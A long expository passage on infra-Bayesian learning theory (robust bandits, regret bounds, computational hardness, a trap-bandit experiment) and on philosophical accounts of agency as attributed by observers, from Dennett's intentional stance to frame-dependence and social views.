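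Kosoy leans towards thinking that agents should not be expected to succeed in the transparent problem. An agent that was certain the box would be empty and then sees a full one has to discard the hypothesis that ruled this out, so it can't carry out a plan that depends on that hypothesis. She adds that every decision theory needs some limit on which problems are fair, since anyone can invent a problem that rewards agents for choosing the first option in alphabetical order. Her critic answered that a good learner should solve the transparent problem anyway. That demand seems reasonable because the transparent problem, unlike the alphabetical one, rewards an agent for what it would do and not for how it reasons. Kosoy has since noted that an agent following infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant of the theory that treats the agent as part of the physical world, would one-box in a repeated version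 of the transparent problem.

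## What infra-Bayesian agents can learn, and at what cost

Most of the infra-Bayesian agents described so far knew from the start which credal sets applied to them. The conservation group knew the range for the tigers' chance of extinction, and the agent programmed to face Newcomb's problem knew how accurate the predictor was. A learner has to discover these facts, and it loses reward while doing so. Theorists know most about this loss in bandit problems, where every round offers the same arms and no mistake is permanent.

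### The robust bandit game

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm of a bandit a credal set instead of a single distribution. She has since renamed the problem the robust bandit. A hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner has a list of hypotheses and knows how reward depends on the arm and the outcome, but it doesn't know which hypothesis, h\*, is true. Each round t has four steps:

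1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. An adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ in the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from $P_t$, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The adversary stands for everything the true hypothesis leaves open. It can choose differently every round and can react to all that has happened so far. The worst-case value of an arm, and the best such value under the true hypothesis, are

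$$v_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad V^* = \max_x v_{h^*}(x)$$

and the regret over T rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

Kosoy illustrates the game with a city that resets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis fixes the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, and the learner has to estimate both. No hypothesis specifies how people divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. In this model the city can protect itself by giving both junctions the same timings, because the total waiting time then doesn't depend on where people go. How long the lights should stay green still depends on the two averages.

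### What the learner competes with

When the truth may be missing from a learner's hypotheses, theorists usually turn to agnostic learning. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in some class, judged in hindsight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that this can work in bandits if the class is small, but the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and impossibility results are easy to prove when there are infinitely many. Agnostic learning is harder in problems with several steps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

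A robust bandit learner is judged only against V\*, the reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. V\* is an easier target than the best arm in hindsight. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least V\* a round on average whatever the adversary does, so the best arm in hindsight does too. A learner that matches the best arm in hindsight therefore also matches V\*, but the reverse does not hold. In the earlier bandit with interval chances, always pulling the second arm has no regret against V\*, but its regret against the best arm in hindsight can reach 0.3 a round.

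The robust bandit still assumes realizability, but in a much weaker form. The environment only has to stay inside the credal sets of one hypothesis on the list.

### Learning linear laws

Kosoy proved that a learner can keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses are linear. Each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the expected outcome, as the traffic laws do, and hypotheses differ only in a limited number of unknown parameters. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. If regret were exactly √T, it would average 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. The bound applies even with infinitely many arms.

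Her algorithm follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, selects the one with the highest worst-case value, and plays that hypothesis's best arm. This is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but still assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. If the arm yields at least the worst-case value, the learner has little regret. If it doesn't, the learner can discard that hypothesis and many like it.

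The bound also depends on the geometry of the laws. Each law corresponds to a flat slice of the set of possible outcomes. When a slice barely touches the edge of that set, a tiny error about the law becomes a large error about what the law allows. Kosoy proved that no algorithm can avoid this. For one family of hypotheses, with arms on a sphere in D dimensions, regret in the limiting case grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for D = 11 and $T^{0.98}$ for D = 101. In that limit, the laws are inequalities that place the expected outcome on one side of a plane. So a law that sets a lower bound on an average, perhaps the most natural kind of partial law, can be far harder to learn than one that fixes the average exactly.

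### Which lists of hypotheses a learner can handle

Appel and Kosoy looked for a general test of whether a list of hypotheses is learnable. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues devised for ordinary hypotheses with one distribution per action. Suppose the agent currently predicts the distribution $\bar M(a)$ for each action a, and let $f^M(a)$ be the expected reward of a under hypothesis M. One version of the coefficient is

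$$\min_{p}\; \max_{M} \Big\{ \max_a f^M(a) - E_{a \sim p}[f^M(a)] \;\Big|\; E_{a \sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a), M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}$$

Here p is the agent's randomised choice of action, and D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. The maximum covers only hypotheses that the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from its current prediction. The coefficient is large when the agent would miss a lot of reward if one of these hypotheses were true. For example, if a hundred arms all seem to yield a reward of 0.5, one of them might really yield 0.6. An agent that spreads its pulls evenly pulls that arm only once in a hundred times, so it collects little evidence that the arm is better.

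For robust hypotheses, the distance must be one-sided. A hypothesis allows every distribution in its credal set, so a prediction conflicts with the hypothesis only to the extent that it lies outside the set. Appel and Kosoy also replaced the sharp cut-off at ε² with a gradual one and called the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^p$ and the agent has a good prediction method, its regret grows roughly as $T^{1-p/2}$. For $p = 1/2$ this gives $T^{3/4}$, but the corresponding lower bound is only about $T^{1/2}$, so the exact rate remains unknown. The bounds do show that an algorithm can keep regret within $T^c$ for some fixed $c < 1$ if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and prediction errors accumulate slowly enough, but that no algorithm can do this if the coefficient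 shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$.

Appel and Kosoy used this theory to improve the regret bound for linear laws, which now grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters rather than the square of that number. They also gave a regret bound for decision processes like the tiger model, for an agent that has to learn the credal sets over many episodes. This bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power. Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm.

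### A market of partial laws

Appel and Kosoy's agent gets its predictions from a kind of prediction market, an idea they took partly from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method of logical induction. In logical induction, the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements are prices, and the traders are computer programs that buy and sell bets on the statements. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can turn a limited stake into unlimited profit. For example, if no efficient program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of a bet that such a digit is 7 will tend towards 0.1, because a simple trader could repeatedly profit from any other price.

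In Appel and Kosoy's market, each hypothesis has its own bettor, whose wealth plays the role of the hypothesis's probability. The algorithm sets the odds on each round so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits on average when the odds fall outside its credal sets. Its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the odds can't stay outside those sets for long. The market suits partial laws because a bettor doesn't have to bet on questions its hypothesis leaves open.

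The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor who wagers that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose that under the true law an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, and it actually gives 0.8. Odds that imply a reward of 0.9 are consistent with the law, so the law's own bettor can't profit from them, but they would mislead the agent. The pessimist profits from such errors, which limits their total size.

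### A learner that runs in polynomial time

A regret bound is of little use if each choice takes longer than the age of the universe. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits for which a learner needs only polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds and the size of the problem's description. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which can have any number of dimensions, and reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of equations

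$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

linking the arm x to the expected outcome y, and the learner doesn't know B, C or d. If it writes each pair as one longer vector w = (1, x, y), all the pairs that the true law allows lie in a flat subspace through the origin. To learn the law is to learn this subspace. The adversary can hide part of it by never using some directions, but directions it never uses do the learner no harm.

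The simpler of their two algorithms divides the T rounds into blocks of n. It represents information about the subspace as an ellipsoid, which starts as a ball of radius 1/√n around the origin.

1. For each arm x, the learner finds the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. These are the expected outcomes it currently thinks possible.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, the learner chooses that arm. Otherwise it chooses the arm whose lowest reward over these outcomes is highest.
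3. It plays the chosen arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes it sees.
4. If the arm and this average give a point outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. If the point is inside, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
5. The next block begins at step 1.

A small ellipsoid credits the adversary with fewer options than it has, so the learner tends to overestimate what each arm guarantees. When a block's average lands inside the ellipsoid, the arm has paid at least as much as the learner expected. Any regret then comes from noise in the averages, which costs about 1/√n a round, or √n over the block. When the average lands outside, the whole block may be wasted, at a cost proportional to n. But each such surprise increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. Leaving out constants, total regret is at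 most about

$$\frac{T}{n}\cdot\sqrt{n} \;+\; n \log n$$

If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms balance at $n = T^{2/3}$, and regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$. For example, over a million rounds, the learner would play 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and each term would be about 10,000.

The better algorithm recomputes the average after every round instead of waiting for a block to finish. It ends the block as soon as the evidence against its current guess is strong enough, so it drops a badly wrong guess after only a few rounds. It also scores arms differently, letting the adversary use any outcome but adding a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. This brings regret down to the order of √T, about 1,000 for a million rounds before constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T. Kosoy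 and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T.

The hard part of the computation is step 2, which searches infinitely many arms for the one with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which turns the whole step into one maximisation. This problem has only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have, and Daniel Bienstock had already shown how to solve such problems in polynomial time.

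### Where fast learning stops

Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, so a fast learner for any of the hard versions below would also give fast algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

| Change to the problem | Fast learner? |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |
| Arms form a simplex | Yes, using a standard bandit algorithm on its corners |
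| Arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |
| The coefficients C may depend on the arm | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a similar shape in more dimensions. The possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the hard case in the first row arises very naturally. Another of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs each month and sees which of three symptoms appear. Three symptoms give eight possible outcomes, which is manageable, but thirty would give over a billion.

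In each of the hard cases in the table, finding the best arm is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak show this for simplex outcomes and cube-shaped arms by encoding the known hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In this encoding, the best arm gives the best division, and a learner with low regret would have to find that arm. Running such a learner on a simulated bandit would therefore solve the network problem.

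Learning can be hard even when the best arm is easy to find from the true hypothesis. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, the true hypothesis specifies a hidden group of k points in a network and guarantees that every pair in the group is linked. Someone who knows the group can write down the best arm immediately. But the adversary can show the same network every round, and the learner then earns the full reward only by finding k points that are all linked to one another, which is another NP-hard problem.

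### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tested it mainly on the trap bandit, the earlier experiment with the dangerous arm. The arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and in risky worlds the better arm sometimes gives −1,000. Only the Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. Most agents are greedy, which means they always take the action that currently looks best. One uses Thompson sampling, so it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true.

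| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

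In risky worlds, the badly wrong prior raised the greedy Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate from 0.04 to 0.65. The figures fit a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm and runs of 100 pulls. The trapped arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. A median regret of 609.6 equals about 63 pulls of the trapped arm, so the agent apparently kept pulling it until a catastrophe led it to switch arms or the run ended.

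The same arithmetic shows that the result depends heavily on that prior. Let q be the probability that a greedy Bayesian gives to a risky world. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it prefers that arm only if 0.7 − 10q is above 0.3, so q must be below 0.04. A Bayesian that started with a 5 percent chance of danger, when the real chance was 99 percent, would have avoided the trapped arm just as the infra-Bayesian did. The experiment shows that leaving a probability open can protect an agent from a very bad guess, but a fairly modest prior probability of danger would have given the same protection.

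In safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It never tried the better arm long enough to learn that it was safe, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

An implementation this small can show that the update and the maximin rule run as intended, and it measures the trade-off between the two kinds of world. The program doesn't handle many hypotheses or actions that change the state of the world, so it can't show how the method would perform with either. The programmers also told the agent exactly what the danger was, whereas an agent in an open world may not have the relevant danger among its hypotheses.

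### How cautious the agent has to be

Much of the agent's poor result in safe worlds comes from how the programmers arranged the hypotheses, rather than from worst-case choice itself. They put safe and risky worlds into one Knightian union, so the agent could never aim for more than the 0.3 that it could guarantee in both. If they had listed "safe" and "risky" as two separate hypotheses in a robust bandit, V\* in a safe world would be 0.7. A learner with low regret would eventually have to earn nearly that much, which means testing the suspicious arm. In a risky world, it would make about a hundred tests before the first catastrophe and lose about 960. In a safe world, it would gain 0.4 a round and need 2,400 rounds to gain as much, so testing is a bad idea in a run of 100 rounds but a good one in a run of 100,000.

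Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If "the second arm pays at least 0.4" and "the first arm pays at least 0.6" are both true and both on the learner's list, it ends up earning about 0.6. The learner therefore benefits from a favourable environment as long as some hypothesis on its list describes what makes that environment favourable.

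The objection still applies to uncertainty that stays inside a credal set. If an agent leaves entirely open whether a meteor is about to destroy the Earth, its worst case is always the meteor. All it can still affect in that case is how people spend their last hours, so it devotes itself to helping them say goodbye. It would behave more sensibly if it gave the meteor a small prior probability, as infra-Bayesianism allows. But then the designer has to decide which uncertainties should get probabilities, and the maximin rule doesn't help with that decision.

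### How detailed a useful law must be

David Matolcsi has objected that useful laws may have to be as detailed as the Bayesian hypotheses they are meant to replace. In the traffic example, if the law covered only the crossing road, the adversary could fill the other two roads every day, and the city would have to set its lights for permanent holiday traffic. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot that describes objects with ordinary probabilities and people with credal sets. If those sets allow any behaviour, people could switch the robot off each morning, and every policy would have the same worthless guarantee. The robot's law has to rule out this and every other way people could make its work pointless.

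A defender can reply that a law needs detail only where reward depends on it. The city's law leaves open where people go, and when the timings are equal, the agent loses no reward as a result. The robot needs to know that people will rarely unplug it, but it doesn't need a probability for each thing they might say. A Bayesian hypothesis must supply all those probabilities, and errors in the irrelevant ones can lead the agent to prefer a worse hypothesis, as they did with the odd and even bits.

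This answers the claim that partial laws save nothing, but doesn't show that they save enough. The regret theorems don't settle this either, because they measure regret relative to V\*. If the true law is so loose that V\* is close to what doing nothing would earn, a learner can have almost no regret and still be useless. The examples in this literature use hand-picked laws of a convenient size. Until someone finds useful laws for a messy environment that wasn't designed for the purpose, Matolcsi's objection seems the most serious one facing the programme.

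### Traps

In learning theory, a trap is a mistake the agent can never undo. Suppose a machine has two levers. One gives a reward of 1 every round for ever and the other breaks the machine for good, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever lever it pulls first, in one possible world it gets no reward from then on, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Choosing by coin toss halves the expected loss in the worse world but doesn't change the rate of growth.

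Bayesian learners face the same difficulty, so traps are no reason to prefer them. Theorists usually assume there are no traps, for instance by dividing time into episodes and resetting the world after each one. Robust bandits reset every round. Even the trap bandit contains no trap in this sense, because an agent that loses 1,000 can recover. The regret bounds therefore do not cover irreversible mistakes, which are among the mistakes AI safety researchers worry about most.

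The maximin rule offers some protection if the agent also has a harmless option. Suppose a third lever always gives a reward of 0.3. An agent that is uncertain which of the other two is dangerous will pull the third one forever, so it avoids the trap but never learns which of the other levers would give a higher reward. To do better, it needs outside information, such as a manual or advice from a person who knows the machine.

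### The distance to practical agents

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which developers don't build from credal sets or program to choose actions by the maximin rule. The efficient robust learner requires balls and linear equations, and the learner that has been programmed handles a few hypotheses about a two-armed bandit. Both are of very little use for predicting what a language model will do next year.

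Kosoy and Pathak claim only "a small step" towards alignment. They argue that an AI system has to learn about people and other AI systems, some as complex as itself, so its hypotheses will never include the whole truth. In their view, researchers need to know which guarantees are possible in such a world before they can ask whether a particular system has them. This is a sensible reason to do the research, but it doesn't indicate when the results will apply to systems in use.

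The next goal is an efficient learning algorithm for problems in which actions change the state of the world. Appel and Kosoy note that a polynomial-time algorithm already exists for a closely related problem, learning to play a game with changing states against an opponent. But that algorithm works only if the agent can observe each of the opponent's moves. In a robust decision process, the opponent represents whatever the agent's laws leave unspecified, and its moves are distributions, which the agent never observes.

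## Agency as something an observer attributes

For the agents described so far, someone wrote down the hypotheses, rewards and possible actions. A trained neural network has no such specification, so its developers can read every number in it and still not know what goals it has, if any. To call it an agent, an observer has to attribute beliefs and goals to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people do this with every agent, including one another, and that the predictions it makes possible justify the practice.

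### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. The design stance assumes the system works as its designer intended. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

| Stance | Thermostat set to 20°C | Chess program |
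|---|---|---|
| Physical | A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit | Currents flow through billions of transistors |
| Design | The heater comes on below 20°C | The code searches several moves ahead and plays the move with the best score |
| Intentional | It wants the room at 20°C and believes that the room is colder | It wants to win and sees that the opponent's queen is undefended |

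All three stances quickly yield the prediction that the thermostat will turn on the heater, so describing what it wants adds nothing to the design stance. For the chess program, the physical stance is unusable in practice, and the design stance requires working through the whole search. Someone using the intentional stance can predict within seconds, without access to the code, that the program will take the queen. But they can't use it to predict which of two equally good moves the program will choose, or what will happen if a chip overheats.

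*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out Dennett's procedure. The observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. As a rule of thumb, the observer assumes the system believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its desires. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and then lowers the standard as needed, for example by not expecting a chess program that looks only four moves ahead to see a trap that takes six.

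Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". This makes agency depend partly on the observer. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would not need to treat humans as agents. But observers can't decide whether their predictions come true, and Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he thought only someone using the intentional stance could detect it.

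Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's essay, objected that the past success of the intentional stance is not enough to support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments concern behaviour in situations no one has yet observed, and past success doesn't explain why the stance should keep working there. The chess program plays as if it wanted to win, but this gives no reason to expect it to stop its owner from switching it off when it was in a lost position. jbkjr agreed that such a prediction needs further evidence, for instance about how the system works inside.

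### The rock that wants to lie still

If every object counts as an agent, calling something an agent tells us nothing. An observer who says that a rock wants to lie still will nearly always predict its behaviour correctly. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one could even attribute to the rock the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also recall a classic result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal.

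Dennett's criterion compares the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, with other ways of predicting that behaviour. Attributing to a rock the desire to stay where it is saves the observer no work, because physics already predicts that it will stay there. Attributing beliefs and desires to a chess program, however, spares the observer millions of steps of calculation.

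Another answer looks at whether the attributed beliefs ever change. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must itself be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version in which the observer supplies the model. The observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of the regulator and its surroundings, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The regulator is good if some non-empty set R lies inside the good set and the combined system, once in R, never leaves it. When the regulator is in internal state x, the observer credits it with the belief that its surroundings are in one of the states that R pairs with x:

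$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each action and observation, they still include every state of the surroundings that remains possible. So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its surroundings.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. But a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use this contrast to explain why some models are trivial, and expect many systems to fall somewhere in between. This seems better than denying that the doorstop can have a model, because it identifies what the doorstop lacks.

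### Giving meaning to a machine's states

Research on "as-if" agency concerns what it takes to treat a system consistently as an agent. It leaves open the long-debated philosophical question of whether a system such as a thermostat is a real agent or only behaves like one. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) introduced the interpretation map, a function ψ that assigns to each internal state m of a machine a probability distribution over some hidden state h of the world. The observer also supplies a model κ of how the hidden state changes and produces the machine's inputs.

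Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision process whose state the agent can't see directly. Suppose the machine is in state m, takes action a, receives input i and moves to state m′. The interpretation is consistent if the belief assigned to m′ is what Bayes' rule gives:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,\,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, a)\,\psi(h \mid m)}$$

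This must hold for every input that has positive probability under the model. To interpret the machine as an agent, the observer also chooses rewards, and the machine's action in each state must be the best one given the belief assigned to that state. The machine never receives these rewards. Its beliefs do not have to be true, because both conditions concern only the machine and the observer's model, not the machine's real surroundings.

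A thermostat with two internal states shows how much freedom this leaves. At the start of each minute, its sensor reports "cold" or "warm". After "cold", the thermostat enters state C and runs the heater for that minute. After "warm", it enters state W and leaves the heater off. Two observers both model the room as equally likely to be cold or warm each minute, whatever happened before.

The first observer supposes that the thermostat trusts its sensor, which is right 80 percent of the time, and wants comfort. It gets a reward of 1 for heating a cold room or leaving the heater off in a warm one. The second observer supposes that the thermostat thinks the sensor is wired backwards, and so is wrong 80 percent of the time, and that it wants discomfort. It gets a reward of 1 for heating a warm room or leaving the heater off in a cold one.

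| State | Attributed goal | Probability that the room is cold | Expected reward, heater on | Expected reward, heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Comfort | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | Discomfort | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| W | Comfort | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| W | Discomfort | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both interpretations satisfy both conditions and predict the same action after every possible series of reports, so no experiment on the thermostat alone could favour one over the other. In the 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues suggest that the wider context might favour one, for example if the designer intended a particular interpretation. The designer's intention can settle the matter for a thermostat, but it is less helpful for a trained neural network, because training may have produced goals that its developers did not intend.

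Consistency excludes some interpretations. Suppose an observer says that the room's temperature never changes and that the sensor is right 80 percent of the time. If the thermostat in state C assigns a probability of 0.8 to "cold", a second report of "cold" should raise that to 0.94, but the thermostat stays in state C, where the probability is still 0.8. This model is consistent only if the thermostat is certain of the same temperature in both states.

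The condition can also exclude too much. Virgo and colleagues showed that a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if every transition between states is possible. Suppose the thermostat has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the wrong state. After "cold" it could be in either C or W, so an observer must assign the same belief to both states, and that belief can never change. Every real thermostat is slightly unreliable, so a usable theory has to allow approximate updating, which this one does not.

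### Goals inferred from behaviour alone

Interpretation maps require access to a machine's internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use only the machine's outward behaviour, which they represent as a transducer. A transducer gives probabilities for the next output and, for each pair of output and input, a transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. This definition is coinductive, meaning that it describes an endless process by one step and what follows it, without a base case.

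The observer pairs the system with a "teleo-environment", a second transducer that receives the system's actions and returns observations. The teleo-environment also produces a success signal, which the system never sees. The goal attributed to the system is to make success happen at least once. If the system's behaviour makes this as probable as possible, the observer may attribute the teleo-environment to the system as a description of what it believes and wants.

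Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, and otherwise leads to situation Y. The system can't tell X and Y apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so B is the best choice, even though ordinary updating makes X nine times as likely as Y. To keep describing the system as pursuing success from this point on, the observer has to attribute to it the belief that it has not succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. As in the infra-Bayesian update, what the agent wants affects how its beliefs change. The observer can restore ordinary updating by attributing a different teleo-environment, in which success can happen only once.

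The framework also makes the triviality problem precise. A system's behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when the system is deterministic. The proof that every deterministic system qualifies uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour leaves no chance of success. Even a rock qualifies, so an observer can't use behaviour to distinguish agents from other systems without first limiting which goals to consider.

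*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the companion paper, acknowledges that the framework can't yet rank attributions, and suggests that limits on memory and computation may help. Such limits can change which behaviour is best. For example, suppose a driver with no memory needs to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits. Any deterministic rule fails, because the driver either turns off at the first exit or never turns off. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be the best choice for an agent without memory, even though it would look aimless in an ideal agent.

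### Relative to a frame, or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that no one can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They start from a common definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice.

In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two. Agency is therefore relative to the choice of boundary but not arbitrary, just as the population of London depends on where one draws the city's boundary but is a matter of fact once the boundary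 is set.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the observer's causal model. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. A causal test can find an agent under one choice of variables and not under another. But experiments can settle what causes what among the chosen variables, and some choices are plainly bad, such as a model of the falling wall that leaves out the ball.

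The real risk of arbitrariness lies in the condition about goals. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always outputs "20°C". One could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°C, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Predictive usefulness rules out this goal, because "the output never changes" predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well. But it can't settle whether a thermostat's goal is comfort or discomfort, so that choice is arbitrary as far as the machine's own behaviour goes.

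Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input can be called adaptive because its actions vary with its inputs, or fixed because its rule never changes. Both descriptions are correct, and they don't conflict once it is clear which kind of change each refers to.

The argument shows more firmly that agency is relative than that it is arbitrary. Velocity is also relative to a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a frame, and the principles for choosing one, to later work. Until someone supplies them, two researchers who disagree about a system's agency may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame.

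### Agency as a social relation

Dennett's observer could be a single person making predictions. Many sociologists and anthropologists instead study how communities decide who counts as an agent. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) uses this work to dispute that agency is a property an AI model can have more or less of. It cites the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who held that nobody can measure agency as a quantity and that researchers should study how it works in particular times and places. Some languages make it easier for anthropologists to find evidence of whom speakers treat as an agent. Samoan speakers, for example, can mark the word for a boy differently when he throws a rock than when he falls.

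On this view, the question about AI is when people begin to treat a system as able to answer for its actions. The sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues call this the social licensing of agency. In one of Anicker's studies, some people found a chatbot agent-like after talking to it and others did not.

Attributing agency can also shift blame. The sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, even a door closer. Monica Casper, another sociologist, warned that attributing agency to nonhumans in this way can hide the responsibility of the people behind them. Timaite and Castelle apply this warning to AI companies, which might avoid blame for harm by persuading the public that their systems act on their own. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, examining its circuits cannot determine whether the commander, the manufacturer or nobody should be held responsible.

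The social account is convincing about responsibility, which people do assign to one another through shared practices, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss talk of "increasing agency" in AI systems. That phrase often refers to how long a system can work towards a goal without help, which could increase even if everyone stopped calling such systems agents. If a community agreed that its chess programs were not agents, the programs would still capture queens that players left undefended, and players would still predict the programs' moves better by assuming that the programs were trying to win.

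The philosopher Christian List develops this realist position in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and in the same way, if we need beliefs and goals to explain a system, that is evidence that it really is an agent. Describing the system's algorithm doesn't show that it isn't an agent, just as describing voters' neurons doesn't show that they have no preferences.

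List's argument explains why observers with different customs and interests would all predict a chess program better by attributing the same goal to it, which a purely social account has trouble explaining. But the argument gives more support to the claim that a system is an agent than to any claim about what the agent wants. The two interpretations of the two-state thermostat explain its behaviour equally well, yet at most one can describe its real goal.

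### Is agency a natural kind?

AI safety researchers have recently disagreed about whether agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world itself is divided, as "gold" does and "weed" does not. Those who deny that it is compare agency to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit regarded as a convenient summary of other facts. For agency, these facts might include how a system maintains a boundary, models itself and processes information.

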